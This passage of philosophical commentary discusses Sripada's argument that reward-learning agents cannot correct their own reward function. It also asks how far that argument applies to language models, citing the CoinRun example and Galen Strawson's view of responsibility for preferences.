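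Sripada considers several ways to escape this constraint. Giving the agent more choices, or some random ones, wouldn't remove it. A second reward function for choosing the first would itself have to come from somewhere. Giving the agent the general aim of doing whatever morality requires doesn't help, since somebody could equally have given it the aim of serving its own interests. The most interesting reply is that rewards are like a person's initial degrees of belief, which enough evidence can correct wherever they start. Sripada answers that initial beliefs correspond to an agent's first estimates of value, which learning does correct. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which we judge beliefs, and evidence doesn't revise that standard.

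The argument fits language models less well than it fits the cheese-seeker. The CoinRun network earned rewards only for coins but learned to run past them, so a trained system need not pursue what its reward function favored. Sripada could attribute this to ignorance or incompetence. But once developers have fixed a language model's weights, it may receive no rewards, and what it pursues depends on prediction training, past rewards and the current user's instructions. Sripada could say that the model chose none of these. That would bring him close to Galen Strawson's argument that people are responsible for an action only if they are responsible for the preferences behind it. Sripada wanted to avoid that premise, which applies to people whether or not they learn from rewards.
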